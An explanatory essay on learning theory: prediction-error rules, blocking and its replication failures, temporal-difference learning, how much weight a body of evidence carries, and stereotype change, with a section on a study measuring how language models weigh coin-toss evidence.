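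The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains the result. With αβ at 0.2 for each cue, 16 trials bring the noise's strength to 0.97. When the light is added, the prediction error is only 0.03, and after eight trials the light has a strength of about 0.014. In the control group, the error starts at 1, and the same eight pairings give the light a strength of 0.49, about 35 times as much.

A model in which every pairing adds weight would predict the same result for both groups. The difference between them matters for the commenter's claim that "intelligent" and "blonde" gain weight together when someone keeps meeting intelligent blonde people. Suppose a man with no opinion about hair colour takes a job in a physics laboratory, where he expects everyone to be clever. Several of his new colleagues are blonde and clever. If people learn as Kamin's rats did, "blonde" gains almost nothing however many of these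 colleagues he meets, because he already expects them to be clever.

Blocking can even favour the less noticeable cue. In an example from *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, a squirrel learns to find fallen fruit by the shape of a tree at a time of year when the tree has no smell. Later the tree also has a strong smell, but the squirrel keeps using the shape. When it encounters the smell without the shape, it doesn't search for fruit.

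The shared prediction error also means that cues can lose strength even when food follows them every time. Suppose a rat learns about a tone and a light separately, until each fully predicts one food pellet and has a strength of 1. The experimenter then presents them together, still followed by one pellet. The total expectation is 2 but the outcome supports only 1, so the error is −1. Each cue drops to 0.80 after the first joint trial, then to 0.68 and 0.61, and both end up near 0.5.

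This effect, called overexpectation, is harder than blocking to explain by counting experiences, because more pairings weaken the association. Rescorla reported it in 1970. Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, includes it among the effects that models of this type predicted before researchers observed them, which supports a theory better than explaining a known result does.

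### The failures to find blocking

For decades blocking seemed well established, with reports of it in rabbits, honey bees, snails and people. Then *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments on mice and rats that looked for blocking and did not find it. The experiments were run in three laboratories, with procedures based on published ones. They were all the animal studies of blocking that the senior researcher had run or supervised since 2004, except for two early ones that were missing details and had also found no blocking.

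"The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect: 15 Failures to Replicate" reports 15 experiments that found no blocking, the effect in which animals learn less about a new cue when it is presented with one that already predicts the outcome. The last experiment was a preregistered replication with 60 rats that followed a published study as closely as possible. Across all 15, the data were nearly eight times as probable if blocking was absent as if it was present. In six of them, animals in both the blocking and control groups responded strongly to the second cue, as expected if learning depends only on how many times the cue and outcome are paired.

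Soto replied that most of these failures were to be expected. Ten of the experiments used two sounds as the paired cues. According to several newer theories, animals tend to treat two similar cues as one combined cue, which weakens or removes blocking. In three other experiments, including the exact replication, animals in the control group hardly responded to the second cue, so there was little for blocking to reduce. This leaves two failures unexplained, both in mice.

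The reply is good, but Soto knew of no direct test of whether similar cues weaken blocking, and acknowledged that earlier studies had found blocking with cues from the same sense. Maes, Krypotos and Boddez rejected the explanation in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising*.

Seraganian took Soto's side and added a criticism that seems fair. Kamin tested each rat once with the light alone, whereas Maes and colleagues averaged over as many as ten presentations. Without a shock, fear declines in both groups from one presentation to the next, so averaging would shrink any difference between them. Seraganian's broader charge, that Maes and colleagues attacked a distorted version of blocking, seems too strong, because they followed procedures that other laboratories had used to find blocking.

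The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that extra training should hardly matter once *V* has reached its limit, but some evidence conflicts with this. Soto describes work by Sanderson and colleagues in which mice showed blocking of a sound by a light only if they had much more training with the light than they needed to respond fully to it.

Results in people are also mixed. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* had 200 people learn which cues went with an allergy and found blocking, but the effect was only 0.15 standard deviations. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* (2025) tested adults navigating a virtual pool and found no blocking. All its cues were visual, so Soto's explanation could apply there too.

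Even where blocking does occur, surprise may not explain it. *Can We Set Aside Previous Experience in a Familiar Causal Scenario?* describes a rival theory by Nicholas Mackintosh, in which a cue that predicts well attracts attention and leaves less for a new cue. In other theories, the animal learns about the light but doesn't show it, because the noise is a better predictor.

Blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest, so the man in the physics laboratory might still learn something about blonde people. But as Soto points out, there is other evidence against counting pairings. Overexpectation is one example. Another is Rescorla's 1968 finding that rats learn little fear of a tone if shocks are just as common without it, even though they experience as many tones with shocks as rats that do become afraid. The rule can explain the difference if the experimental box counts as a cue,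 because the box comes to predict the shocks and leaves little for the tone to add.

### Why one burn can be enough

The commenter's second claim was that an intense experience can add a lot of weight at once. The Rescorla-Wagner rule allows for this in two ways. The first is a high learning rate, αβ. A flame is hard to miss and a burn hurts, so αβ might be 0.9, and the first burn would take *V* to 90% of its limit.

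A single experience can also produce a strong association if the limit on associative strength is high. If a burn supports a maximum strength of 5 and a mild scratch supports 1, then even with αβ at 0.2 the first burn gives *V* = 1, which is the most that any number of scratches could produce.

These two explanations differ in what a second burn does. With the high rate, it adds only another 9% of the limit, but with the high limit it adds 0.8, nearly as much as the first. The commenter's remark that a person doesn't need many more burns fits the high rate better. Both probably play a part, but the rule doesn't supply the numbers, so researchers have to estimate them from behaviour, as someone would have to for the commenter's weights.

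Learning to avoid a flavour after illness is the best-studied case of very fast learning. A rat that drinks water with a new flavour and then becomes ill will often avoid that flavour from then on, even if this happens only once and the illness comes more than an hour after the drink. Many people develop a similar aversion to a food or drink, such as prawns or tequila, after being ill.

But this learning is selective. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click whenever they licked it. The researchers then made some of the rats ill and gave others a shock. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while the shocked rats avoided the light and click but not the flavour.

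No values of α and β can produce this pattern, because in the rule α depends only on the cue and β only on the outcome. Flavour would need the higher α to explain why rats learn more about flavour than about light when they become ill, but light would need the higher α to explain why they learn more about light when they get a shock. The speed of learning must therefore depend on the particular pair of cue and outcome.

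That also complicates the commenter's idea of inborn weighting. Rats aren't born with a strong enough aversion to new flavours to explain these results. They seem to be born ready to connect flavours with illness, a bias that makes some links easier to learn but gives no weight to any one concept.

### Surprise before the outcome arrives

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event, so it can't represent when a surprise happens within it. It also doesn't predict second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns that a tone predicts food, then experiences a light followed by the tone without food, and ends up responding to the light. Bach Lab gives this finding its AA grade, but under the rule the light should gain no associative strength, because there is no outcome to learn about.

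Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, solves this by letting one prediction learn from the next:

V(now) ← V(now) + η[r + γV(next) − V(now)]

Here *V* is the value estimate, the future reward that a learner predicts from its present situation. *r* is the reward received on the way to the next situation, η is the learning rate, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which can be positive even without a reward if the next situation looks better than the learner expected.

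Suppose a light comes on, a tone follows, and then juice worth 1 arrives. Let η be 0.5 and γ be 1. On the first trial, only the tone gains value, rising to 0.5, because only it leads directly to juice. On the second trial, the light rises to 0.25 because it leads to a tone now worth 0.5, and the tone rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the light reaches 0.5. Over repeated trials, the prediction moves back to the earliest reliable sign of juice.

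Wolfram Schultz found a similar shift when he recorded from monkey brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. At first the cells fired when juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal for the juice and no longer reacted to the juice. If no juice followed the signal, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due. Many neuroscientists took this as evidence that dopamine carries the prediction error of temporal-difference learning.

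### Adding up or averaging

The theories so far describe what a learner expects, whereas the commenter wanted to know what a person will do. Prediction-error rules also differ from the commenter's view that weight adds up over a lifetime. If food follows the bell at random half the time, *V* settles around half its limit and stays there, however many more times the bell rings.

Researchers who study choice have a rule of each kind. The delta rule is a version of Rescorla-Wagner for someone who picks among options and sees what each pick pays. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* sets it out, in slightly different symbols, as:

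E(new) = E(old) + φ(r − E(old))

*E* is the expected payoff of an option, *r* is the reward just received and φ is the learning rate. Only the chosen option's *E* changes. It ends up near the average reward, with recent rewards counting for more. This version keeps φ fixed, though if the odds are stable, it makes sense for φ to fall as experience grows.

The decay rule keeps a total that fades:

E(new) = k · E(old) + r

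Here *k* is the share that carries over from one trial to the next, and *r* is 0 for every option the person didn't choose. All the options fade on every trial. The arithmetic is the same as for the religious services, where *k* was 0.8 and each service added 1. In *Differences in Learning and Persistency Characterizing Behavior in Chronic Pain*, the two main models of how people gamble differ only in whether they use the delta rule or the decay rule.

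The shape of the learning curve can't distinguish the delta rule from the decay rule when there is only one option and it gives the same reward every time. With φ = 0.2, the delta rule expands to E(new) = 0.8 · E(old) + 0.2r, which is the decay rule with *k* = 0.8 on a scale five times smaller. Their predictions differ when some options come up more often than others.

Suppose a woman eats lunch at one café two days out of three and at another on the remaining days. The first serves her a good lunch 65% of the time and the second 75% of the time. A good lunch counts as 1 and a bad one as 0.

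| | Regular café | Occasional café |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days she goes | 67% | 33% |
| Share of lunches that are good | 65% | 75% |
| Delta rule settles near | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Decay rule settles near, if 90% survives each day | 4.3 | 2.5 |

If she could choose freely tomorrow, the delta rule predicts that she would go to the café she visits occasionally, while the decay rule predicts that she would go to her regular one.

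Don and colleagues (2019) gave people a choice of this kind, and they preferred the option that had rewarded them more often in total over the one with the higher success rate. This is some of the best evidence for the commenter's picture, because it concerns actual choices, and those choices seem to depend on an accumulated total. It also means that frequent experience with an option can lead people to choose it over a better one.

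People might favor the option they have seen more often because familiarity alone can increase liking, or because they feel surer about it. The result also doesn't show that they got the odds wrong. The woman might know that the occasional café is better and still walk to the usual one.

Expectation and choice may follow different rules. Overexpectation is very hard to explain if expectations are running totals, and the preference that Don and colleagues found is hard to explain if choices follow averages. If the rules do differ, associative strength could level off while a concept's weight keeps growing with use.

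### Learning that depends on the time between rewards

All the rules so far rest on the commenter's assumption that learning advances one experience at a time. In the simple versions, two animals with the same number of identical pairings should have learned the same amount. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco, challenges that assumption. The researchers trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a quarter-second tone. They counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick in response to the tone, before the sugar water came.

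One group of mice got 50 trials a day, about 60 seconds apart, and needed 94 trials on average to learn. Another got six trials a day, 600 seconds apart, and needed an average of 8.8. Both groups took about an hour and a half of training in total, so nine out of ten trials in the first group had apparently taught the mice nothing extra.

The same pattern held for other intervals. Mice with 30 seconds between trials needed 176 trials, and those with 300 seconds needed about 17. In a version with shocks, tripling the interval cut the number of trials needed to a third.

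Longer intervals bring other differences with them, and Burke and colleagues checked several:

- Mice that got only six trials a day, but 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly per trial as the mice with 50 a day. Fewer rewards per day or more nights of sleep per trial therefore don't explain the result.
- Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their six trials didn't help significantly.
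- Playing other tones during the 600-second waits didn't slow learning.
- Giving chocolate milk during those waits slowed it only a little, to 12 trials. What seems to matter is the time since the last reward of the same kind.

The oddest result came when sugar water followed only half the tones. The tones still came every 60 seconds, so the rewards were about 120 seconds apart. These mice learned after 45 rewards, roughly half as many as the mice rewarded every time. They needed 87 trials in total, including those without a reward, which was about the same as the other mice.

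Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, each unrewarded tone should have undone some of the learning. Unrewarded tones did seem to lower the final level of licking, since the mice that heard them ended up licking less than half as much as the others, and two of the ten never learned to lick at the tone at all. How quickly mice first learn and how strong the habit becomes apparently follow different rules.

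The relationship has limits. With an hour between trials, it predicts that mice should learn after 1.3 trials, but they needed 3.6, though that group had only five mice. It would be rash to extend the finding from minutes to weeks and conclude that monthly churchgoers learn as much in a year as weekly ones. The finding also differs from the advantage of slow learning in the study with pictures of landscapes. That study measured how much people retained three weeks later, whereas the mice with longer waits learned more from each trial in the first place.

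Burke and colleagues explain their results by supposing that mice learn backwards. When a reward arrives, the mouse updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward. It then converts this into what it needs to know, which is how often a reward follows the tone:

p(reward | tone) = p(tone | reward) × p(reward) / p(tone)

If a tone comes before every reward but tones are twice as common as rewards, the chance that a reward follows a tone is 1 × ½, or 50%. The 1 is the share of rewards preceded by a tone, and the ½ is the ratio of rewards to tones. Both must cover the same stretch of the past. A mouse can update the first number only when a reward arrives, so if rewards are ten times rarer, each one must change that estimate ten times as much.

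Their dopamine recordings also fit poorly with the standard account. Under temporal-difference learning, dopamine should begin to rise at a tone that predicts reward and dip when the reward is missing at about the same point in training. In the mice with half the rewards, the rise began after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip didn't begin until after about 107.

Burke and colleagues found that their own model fitted the licking better than a temporal-difference model or an older theory of conditioning did. However, they note that a temporal-difference model comes fairly close if its learning rate is set by hand to grow with the time between rewards. They call this fix ad hoc because nothing in the theory explains why the rate should grow. The results therefore count more against a fixed learning rate per trial than against the general idea of learning from prediction errors.

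## How much evidence stands behind a belief

The simple delta rule has a fixed learning rate, so a surprise of a given size changes an estimate by the same amount whether the estimate comes from eight experiences or eight thousand. That is a mistake when the belief is about something stable, as the example of a coin shows.

### Two beliefs that look alike

Suppose a coin has some fixed but unknown probability of landing heads, and that before the first toss every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is:

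p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The formula follows from an argument about points dropped at random on a line:

1. Drop a marker somewhere on a line of length 1. Its distance from the left end represents the coin's unknown probability of heads.
2. Drop *n* more points, one for each toss. A point to the left of the marker counts as heads, which happens with exactly the probability that the marker represents.
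3. The marker and the *n* points divide the line into n + 2 gaps. If *k* points are to the left of the marker, then k + 1 of the gaps are too.
4. Someone who knows the order of the points but not the distances between them should think the next point equally likely to land in any gap. The chance that it lands to the left of the marker is therefore (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose one person has seen 6 heads in 8 tosses and another has seen 48 in 64. Both then watch the same 16 tosses, which include only 4 heads.

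| | Person who saw 8 tosses | Person who saw 64 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads so far | 6 | 48 |
| Prediction for the next toss | 7/10 = 0.70 | 49/66 = 0.74 |
| Prediction after 16 more tosses with 4 heads | 11/26 = 0.42 | 53/82 = 0.65 |

At first, the two people thought heads was about equally likely and would have paid about the same for a ticket that pays out on heads. Afterwards, one expected tails while the other still expected heads, because the first person's belief rested on 8 observations and the second's on 64. Asking them only how likely heads was would not have revealed this difference in evidence weight.

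### A learning rate that falls

The coin formula can also be written as an update after each toss, where *x* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

p(new) = p(old) + (x − p(old))/(n + 3)

This is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1/(n + 3). The rate is 1/3 for the first toss, 1/11 after 8 tosses and 1/67 after 64. Someone who keeps count still learns from prediction errors, but each error changes their estimate less as the count grows.

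With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, each toss leaves 90% of the old estimate, so about 19% of the starting estimate remains after 16 tosses. Two learners who started at 0.70 and 0.74 would end less than 0.01 apart, both near 0.33, though the exact values depend on the order of the tosses. At each toss, both learners give the old estimate nine times as much weight as the new toss, however many tosses it took to form.

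*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* applies both kinds of model to people who judge how often automated advice is right. One model counts the correct and incorrect advice, and the other adjusts a running estimate after each piece of advice. The second model needs less memory, but it can't distinguish a long record from a short one.

The commenter's model has a related problem because it gives each concept a single number. Suppose every head adds 1 to the weight of "this coin favours heads" and every tail subtracts 1. Then 6 heads in 8 tosses and 34 heads in 64 both leave a weight of 4, though they support probabilities of 0.70 and 0.53 for heads on the next toss. A learner needs two numbers to represent what the evidence indicates and how much of it there is.

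There is some evidence that animals and people learn more slowly as they gain experience. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* analysed 2,630 blocks of trials in which rats chose between options, and estimated higher learning rates for the first ten trials of a block than for the last ten. In *Confidence of probabilistic predictions modulates the cortical response to pain*, people estimated the probabilities of painful stimuli in a sequence. A model that adjusted its updates for confidence fitted their estimates better than delta rules with a fixed learning rate. The best model also needed some forgetting, so people weren't keeping a perfect count of the stimuli.

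### When old evidence goes out of date

Counting every observation equally makes sense only if the world stays the same. Someone who has bought 64 good loaves from a bakery should trust that record less once the baker retires.

If the quantity being estimated keeps drifting a little, the best learning rate stops falling and becomes constant. For example, if the typical drift from one observation to the next is a tenth as large as the random scatter in the observations, the best rate settles just below 0.1. The fixed-rate delta rule then works well.

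If long stable periods end in sudden changes, the rate should fall during each period and jump after a change. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses this formula for the rate:

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Here α is the learning rate, Ω is the probability that the world has just changed, and τ is the learner's relative uncertainty about the current situation. Suppose τ is 0.1 and someone is predicting numbers between 0 and 300. Changes occur on one trial in ten, and between changes the numbers scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 25. If the person predicts 150 and sees 160, Ω is about 0.02 and the learning rate is 0.12. If the person sees 250 instead, Ω and the learning rate are both about 0.99, so the next prediction should be almost 250.

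*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people adjust their learning rates in this way. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct on each trial. They saw beforehand how much each colour would pay if correct, and the less likely colour was sometimes the better bet because it paid more. In the 120-trial stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the 170-trial volatile phase, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the people had the volatile phase first.

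The researchers fitted a delta rule to each person's choices in the later part of each phase. Learning rates were reliably higher in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first.

They also built a statistical model that estimated the current odds, how quickly the odds were changing, and how likely that pace was to stay constant. After 120 stable trials, it assigned a high probability to blue being correct 75% of the time. Fifteen trials after the odds changed to 20% blue, its estimates still left it unclear whether there had been a change. After another 25 trials, its estimate of the odds was precise again, but it now gave further changes a higher probability and so would have adjusted faster to the next one. Its learning rates were within one standard error of the human averages. It also predicted people's choices better than delta rules did, even though the researchers had tuned those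 rules to each person.

The sample of eighteen people was small, and in a second, shorter experiment in a brain scanner the difference between phases was only a trend. But later studies support the result. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* found average learning rates of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low and 0.75 with high. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* found that people have separate learning rates for wins and losses, and that each is higher when that kind of outcome is volatile.

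Most of these models assume a link between uncertainty and learning rate from the start, which is one reason for caution. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* points out that in one common type, the Kalman filter, the learning rate can only fall as uncertainty shrinks. Such a model would poorly describe a person who learned in some other way.

For the commenter's proposal, the result means that no experience adds a fixed amount of weight. The same stale loaf should matter much more to a customer who has heard about a new baker than to one who thinks the bakery never changes.

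### Counting the same evidence twice

A count is also misleading if it includes the same observation more than once. Suppose a friend watches 8 tosses, sees 6 heads and tells you about it ten times. Your predicted probability of heads should be 0.70 after the first telling and stay there. If you mistake each telling for a new set of tosses, you count 60 heads in 80 and predict 0.74.

This double counting hardly changes what you believe in this case, but it raises the evidence weight from 8 to 80, which makes the belief far too hard to correct. After the 16 tosses with 4 heads, you predict 0.66 when you should predict 0.42.

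Different people can also repeat the same evidence. If ten equally accurate reports have errors that correlate at 0.5, perhaps because everyone read the same website, their average is only as informative as the average of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent reports. With a correlation of 0.1, it is as informative as the average of 5.3 independent reports, and with a correlation of 1, it is only as informative as a single report.

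Often a speaker states a conclusion without giving any observations, as the friends in the bar do. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model in which the source is either right or uninformative. Suppose the source says the coin lands heads 75% of the time, and you think there is an 80% chance that the source is right. Your probability of heads should then be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same as that of the person who saw 6 heads in 8 tosses.

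After the 16 tosses with 4 heads, your prediction falls to 0.28, and the probability that the source was right drops from 80% to about 0.2%. With 12 heads, that probability would have risen to 94%. Belief in a source can therefore survive much compatible evidence and then collapse when the evidence clearly contradicts it. Hearing the source repeat its statement should not change your belief, because a wrong source can repeat itself as easily as a right one.

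By this standard, a year of jokes from the same two friends should add almost nothing to the stereotype. The illusory truth effect suggests that people don't fully meet the standard, though it doesn't show that they count each repetition as a new observation.

### Confidence and the amount of evidence

Philosophers have found the weight of evidence hard to measure outside simple cases like the coin. In *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, Peden (2018) notes that there is no accepted way to formalise what Keynes meant. He defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's suggestion that weight depends on how precise a probability the evidence supports. As a rough illustration, the standard deviation of the plausible values for the coin's probability of heads is 0.14 after 6 heads in 8 tosses and 0.05 after 48 in 64.

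Peden uses the measure to answer Karl Popper's paradox of ideal evidence. Before anyone tosses a coin, the probability of heads may be one half, and after a million tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, it is still one half. The evidence has grown without changing the probability, so the probability alone can't represent the state of the evidence.

New evidence always increases weight in Keynes's sense, but it can reduce how much further evidence it should take to change a belief. If a surprising loaf leads the customer to suspect that the bakery has a new baker, she has more evidence than before, but it should now take fewer new observations to change her old belief about the bread.

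People's confidence doesn't closely match the amount of evidence they have. Griffin and Tversky argued in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that people focus too much on the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little on its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, for example, the warmth of the praise is its strength and the writer's credibility is its weight.

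A coin can again illustrate the error. Suppose it favours one side by 60 to 40, and you want to know which side. Each head multiplies the odds that it favours heads by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the lead of heads over tails matters. (In this special case, the commenter's single running total is the right thing to keep.) Three heads in 3 tosses and 18 heads in 33 both give a lead of three, which makes it 77% likely that the coin favours heads, but 3 out of 3 looks much more convincing.

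Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports that, as this implies, people overestimated such probabilities when the sample was small and the proportion extreme, and underestimated them when the sample was large and the proportion moderate. He thought this could reconcile two older findings. Ward Edwards had found people too cautious in revising their beliefs when he showed them large samples with moderate proportions. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found researchers too confident that their results would replicate when those results were fairly strong effects in small samples.

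In another of the studies, people predicted how they and someone they had just met would each act in a series of games that tested cooperation. They were overconfident about the stranger and slightly underconfident about themselves, though they had far more evidence about themselves.

The homebody who avoids a bakery after one stale loaf fits this pattern. The stereotype about blonde people may too, since it is a sweeping claim and the man in the bar has hardly any observations to support it.

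Tversky's report also describes Daniel Ellsberg's finding that people would rather bet on drawing red from a box with 50 red and 50 green balls than from a box whose mixture they don't know. In Tversky's own experiments, when people judged two events equally likely, they preferred to bet on the one from a field they felt they knew. These results suggest that beliefs with the same content can differ in concept weight, partly because of how much people know, or think they know, about the subject.

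### The same evidence in two forms

Li and colleagues used coin tosses to measure evidence weight in language models. They tested nine openly available models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model read a short text about a coin. Some texts listed every toss in order, and others gave only the numbers of heads and tails. A perfect reasoner would treat a full list and a summary of the same tosses as the same evidence.

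The researchers then added new tosses, usually 16, of which either 25% or 75% were heads. They related the model's new prediction to the old and new evidence:

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ is the proportion in the new tosses. The number *a* shows how much the old evidence still affects the prediction, *S* shows how much the new tosses affect it, and *c* is a constant. With *m* new tosses, the evidence weight of the old belief is:

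w = m · a/S

For a perfect reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64. If a model pulls all its answers towards 50%, *a* and *S* shrink by the same factor, so *w* stays the same.

Across the nine models, 64 observations were worth between 20 and 53 when the model read a record and between 9 and 151 when it read a summary. Results also differed between asking for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and asking for the probability of heads on the next one, though the wording should make no difference. The table gives the results for five Qwen models, whose names end with the number of parameters in billions.

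| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models weren't closer to 64 on average. The three largest did treat a record and its summary alike when asked about the next toss, but they gave each at most about half the weight it should have had.

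A more direct test used cases in which a model made nearly the same prediction whether it had read a record or a summary of 64 tosses. The model was then shown the same 16 new tosses in each case. For four of the six smaller models, the prediction moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. Qwen3.8-27B's prediction moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary, and only Qwen3-32B's moved equally far in both cases.

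Even the layout of the text changed how much weight Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave to 16 new tosses. It gave them too much weight when they appeared on a separate line and none when they continued the line of the old record.

### Writing the counts down

The results changed when three of the models reasoned in writing before they answered. They wrote out the number of heads and tails in the old evidence, added the new tosses and calculated an answer from the total. A record of 64 observations and its summary were then each worth 58 to 67 observations.

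The models sometimes miscounted a record, and their answers usually matched the miscount. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B's written count and the true count led to different answers, and the model gave the answer that matched its written count 179 times. Counting also took more text, with the models generating 2.3 to 2.8 times as much for a record of 64 tosses as for its summary.

Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms close to the correct weight, while GPT-6 Sol weighted a summary of 64 observations as if it covered only 39 to 49. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers couldn't see how the models reached their answers and couldn't turn off Claude's reasoning.

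The researchers propose that the models estimate the odds afresh from what they pick up in the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. In one test that supports this, the researchers let Llama-3.1-8B process a record of 64 tosses, then blocked its access to the first 48. The record's effect on the prediction fell to 34% of its earlier size and its evidence weight to 29%, so the model apparently hadn't stored either one elsewhere. But the test can't rule out a separate store of evidence weight, because both quantities fell together.

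### Beliefs without evidence behind them

Researchers can also change a model's prediction by steering it, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal activity. Li and colleagues calculated the difference between a model's activity after records with 75% heads and its activity after records with 25% heads. They added this difference once, near the end of a record of 16 tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, this changed the prediction about as much as real tosses would have.

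Most of the change disappeared after 16 new tosses. Llama-3.1-8B retained at most 12% of it and Qwen3-8B at most 24%, whereas both retained more than 40% of the effect of a real record. The change survived when the models instead read a passage of similar length about a town library, so the new tosses caused the loss.

In Qwen3.8-27B, the steered belief persisted at least as well as a natural one. After 16 new tosses, 34% to 61% of the change remained, compared with 29% of the effect of a real record. Steering therefore doesn't always produce a fragile belief. The fragility also depends on researchers making the change only once, since evidence doesn't remove a pattern that they keep adding throughout the text.

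The researchers tried to increase the evidence weight of a belief by adding the difference in activity between long and short records to a model that had read only 8 tosses, but this didn't work. In Llama-3.1-8B, the belief was still worth only 3 to 5 observations, compared with 17 for a real record of 64 tosses.

The study covers only coins, and the researchers could judge the effects of steering in just three models. They made seven predictions before testing three of the larger models. Predictions about whether the form of the evidence and the question would matter held in five of six cases, but predictions about how they would matter held in only three of the eight cases the researchers could evaluate.

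More importantly for lasting beliefs, the models got all their evidence about the coin from the text they were given. Training changes a model's parameters, so it might make beliefs firm in a different way. Li and colleagues suggest training two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then checking whether contrary evidence changes both predictions equally fast.

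## What a counterexample changes

According to the commenter, when the man meets Sandy, the stereotype loses some weight and he forms a new pattern for Sandy herself. These effects work against each other, because the more completely he treats Sandy as a special case, the less reason he has to think differently about other blonde people. He could also decide that Sandy isn't clever after all, or isn't really blonde, and leave the stereotype as it was.

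### Exceptions that people set aside

Weber and Crocker (1983) compared three models of how a stereotype responds to people who don't fit it. In the bookkeeping model, each observation adjusts the stereotype slightly. In the conversion model, a striking exception can change the stereotype suddenly, while lesser exceptions do little. In the subtyping model, people put the exceptions in a separate subgroup and leave them out when judging the group as a whole.

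To test these models, Weber and Crocker gave people descriptions of lawyers with the same number of traits that contradicted the stereotype, either concentrated in a few lawyers who contradicted it strongly or spread over many. Bookkeeping predicts equal change in the stereotype in both cases. Conversion predicts more change from the few extreme lawyers, and subtyping predicts less.

The stereotype changed less when the contrary traits were concentrated in a few lawyers than when they were spread out, as subtyping predicts. But Weber and Crocker found that bookkeeping described people well when the traits were spread out, so neither model was right in general. Another of their experiments suggested that people set extreme cases aside because those cases seem unrepresentative.

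*Cognitive Models of Stereotype Change* (Johnston and Hewstone, 1992) supports this explanation. Stereotypes again changed most when the contrary traits were spread out, and the only factor that accounted for the change was how typical the exceptions seemed. People also spent longer reading about exceptions than about members who fitted the stereotype, but only when the contrary traits were spread out.

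Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson showed in 1995 that a minor detail can make an exception seem untypical. They had people read about an introverted lawyer. Those who knew nothing else about him came to see lawyers in general as more introverted. Those who were also told that he worked for a small firm, or for a large one, hardly changed their view of lawyers. The size of his firm is no reason to disregard him, but people seem to have treated it as one.

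Extreme exceptions are easier to set aside than moderate ones. Deutsch (2008), in *How Subtyping Shapes Perception*, illustrates this by comparing a very introverted lawyer with a moderately introverted one, and also cites research in which subtyping made the stereotype more extreme. This makes sense because if someone stops counting quiet lawyers as proper lawyers, the remaining ones are more outgoing on average.

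So Sandy may do less to change the man's mind if she is brilliant, hard-working and widely read than if she is an ordinary colleague who is a bit sharper than he expected. If he also learns that she grew up abroad, that gives him a reason to treat her as different.

### How many exceptions it takes

The commenter's answer to subtyping was that people who meet enough exceptions will eventually stop seeing them as exceptions and form the opposite generalisation. Spicer and Sanborn (2017), in *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change*, worked out when this should happen. They suggest that subtyping could result from sorting people into groups sensibly, without any wish to protect the stereotype.

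In their main model, a person sorts people into clusters of similar individuals. For a trait that someone either has or lacks, the estimated chance that a new member of a cluster has it is:

p = (k + α)/(n + 2α)

Here *n* is the number of people in the cluster, *k* is the number with the trait, and α is the strength of the person's prior expectations. When α is 1, this is the formula for the coin. To judge the whole group, the person averages the clusters, weighting each by its size.

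Suppose the man has met 20 blonde people who seemed to fit the stereotype and 10 who didn't, and α is 1. If he puts them all in one cluster, the chance that the next one fits is 21/32, or 0.656. If he puts the two groups in separate clusters, the chance is 21/22 in the first and 1/12 in the second, and the average weighted by cluster size is (20/30)(21/22) + (10/30)(1/12) = 0.664. Separating them protects the stereotype slightly, raising the estimate by about 0.008, because prior expectations have more influence on the smaller cluster.

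Spicer and Sanborn compared this model with two simpler ones. One is the bookkeeping model, which puts everyone in a single cluster. The other forms several clusters but uses only the most probable one, so it leaves out a small subgroup entirely. The table extends the example by varying the number of exceptions while keeping the 20 people who fit the stereotype.

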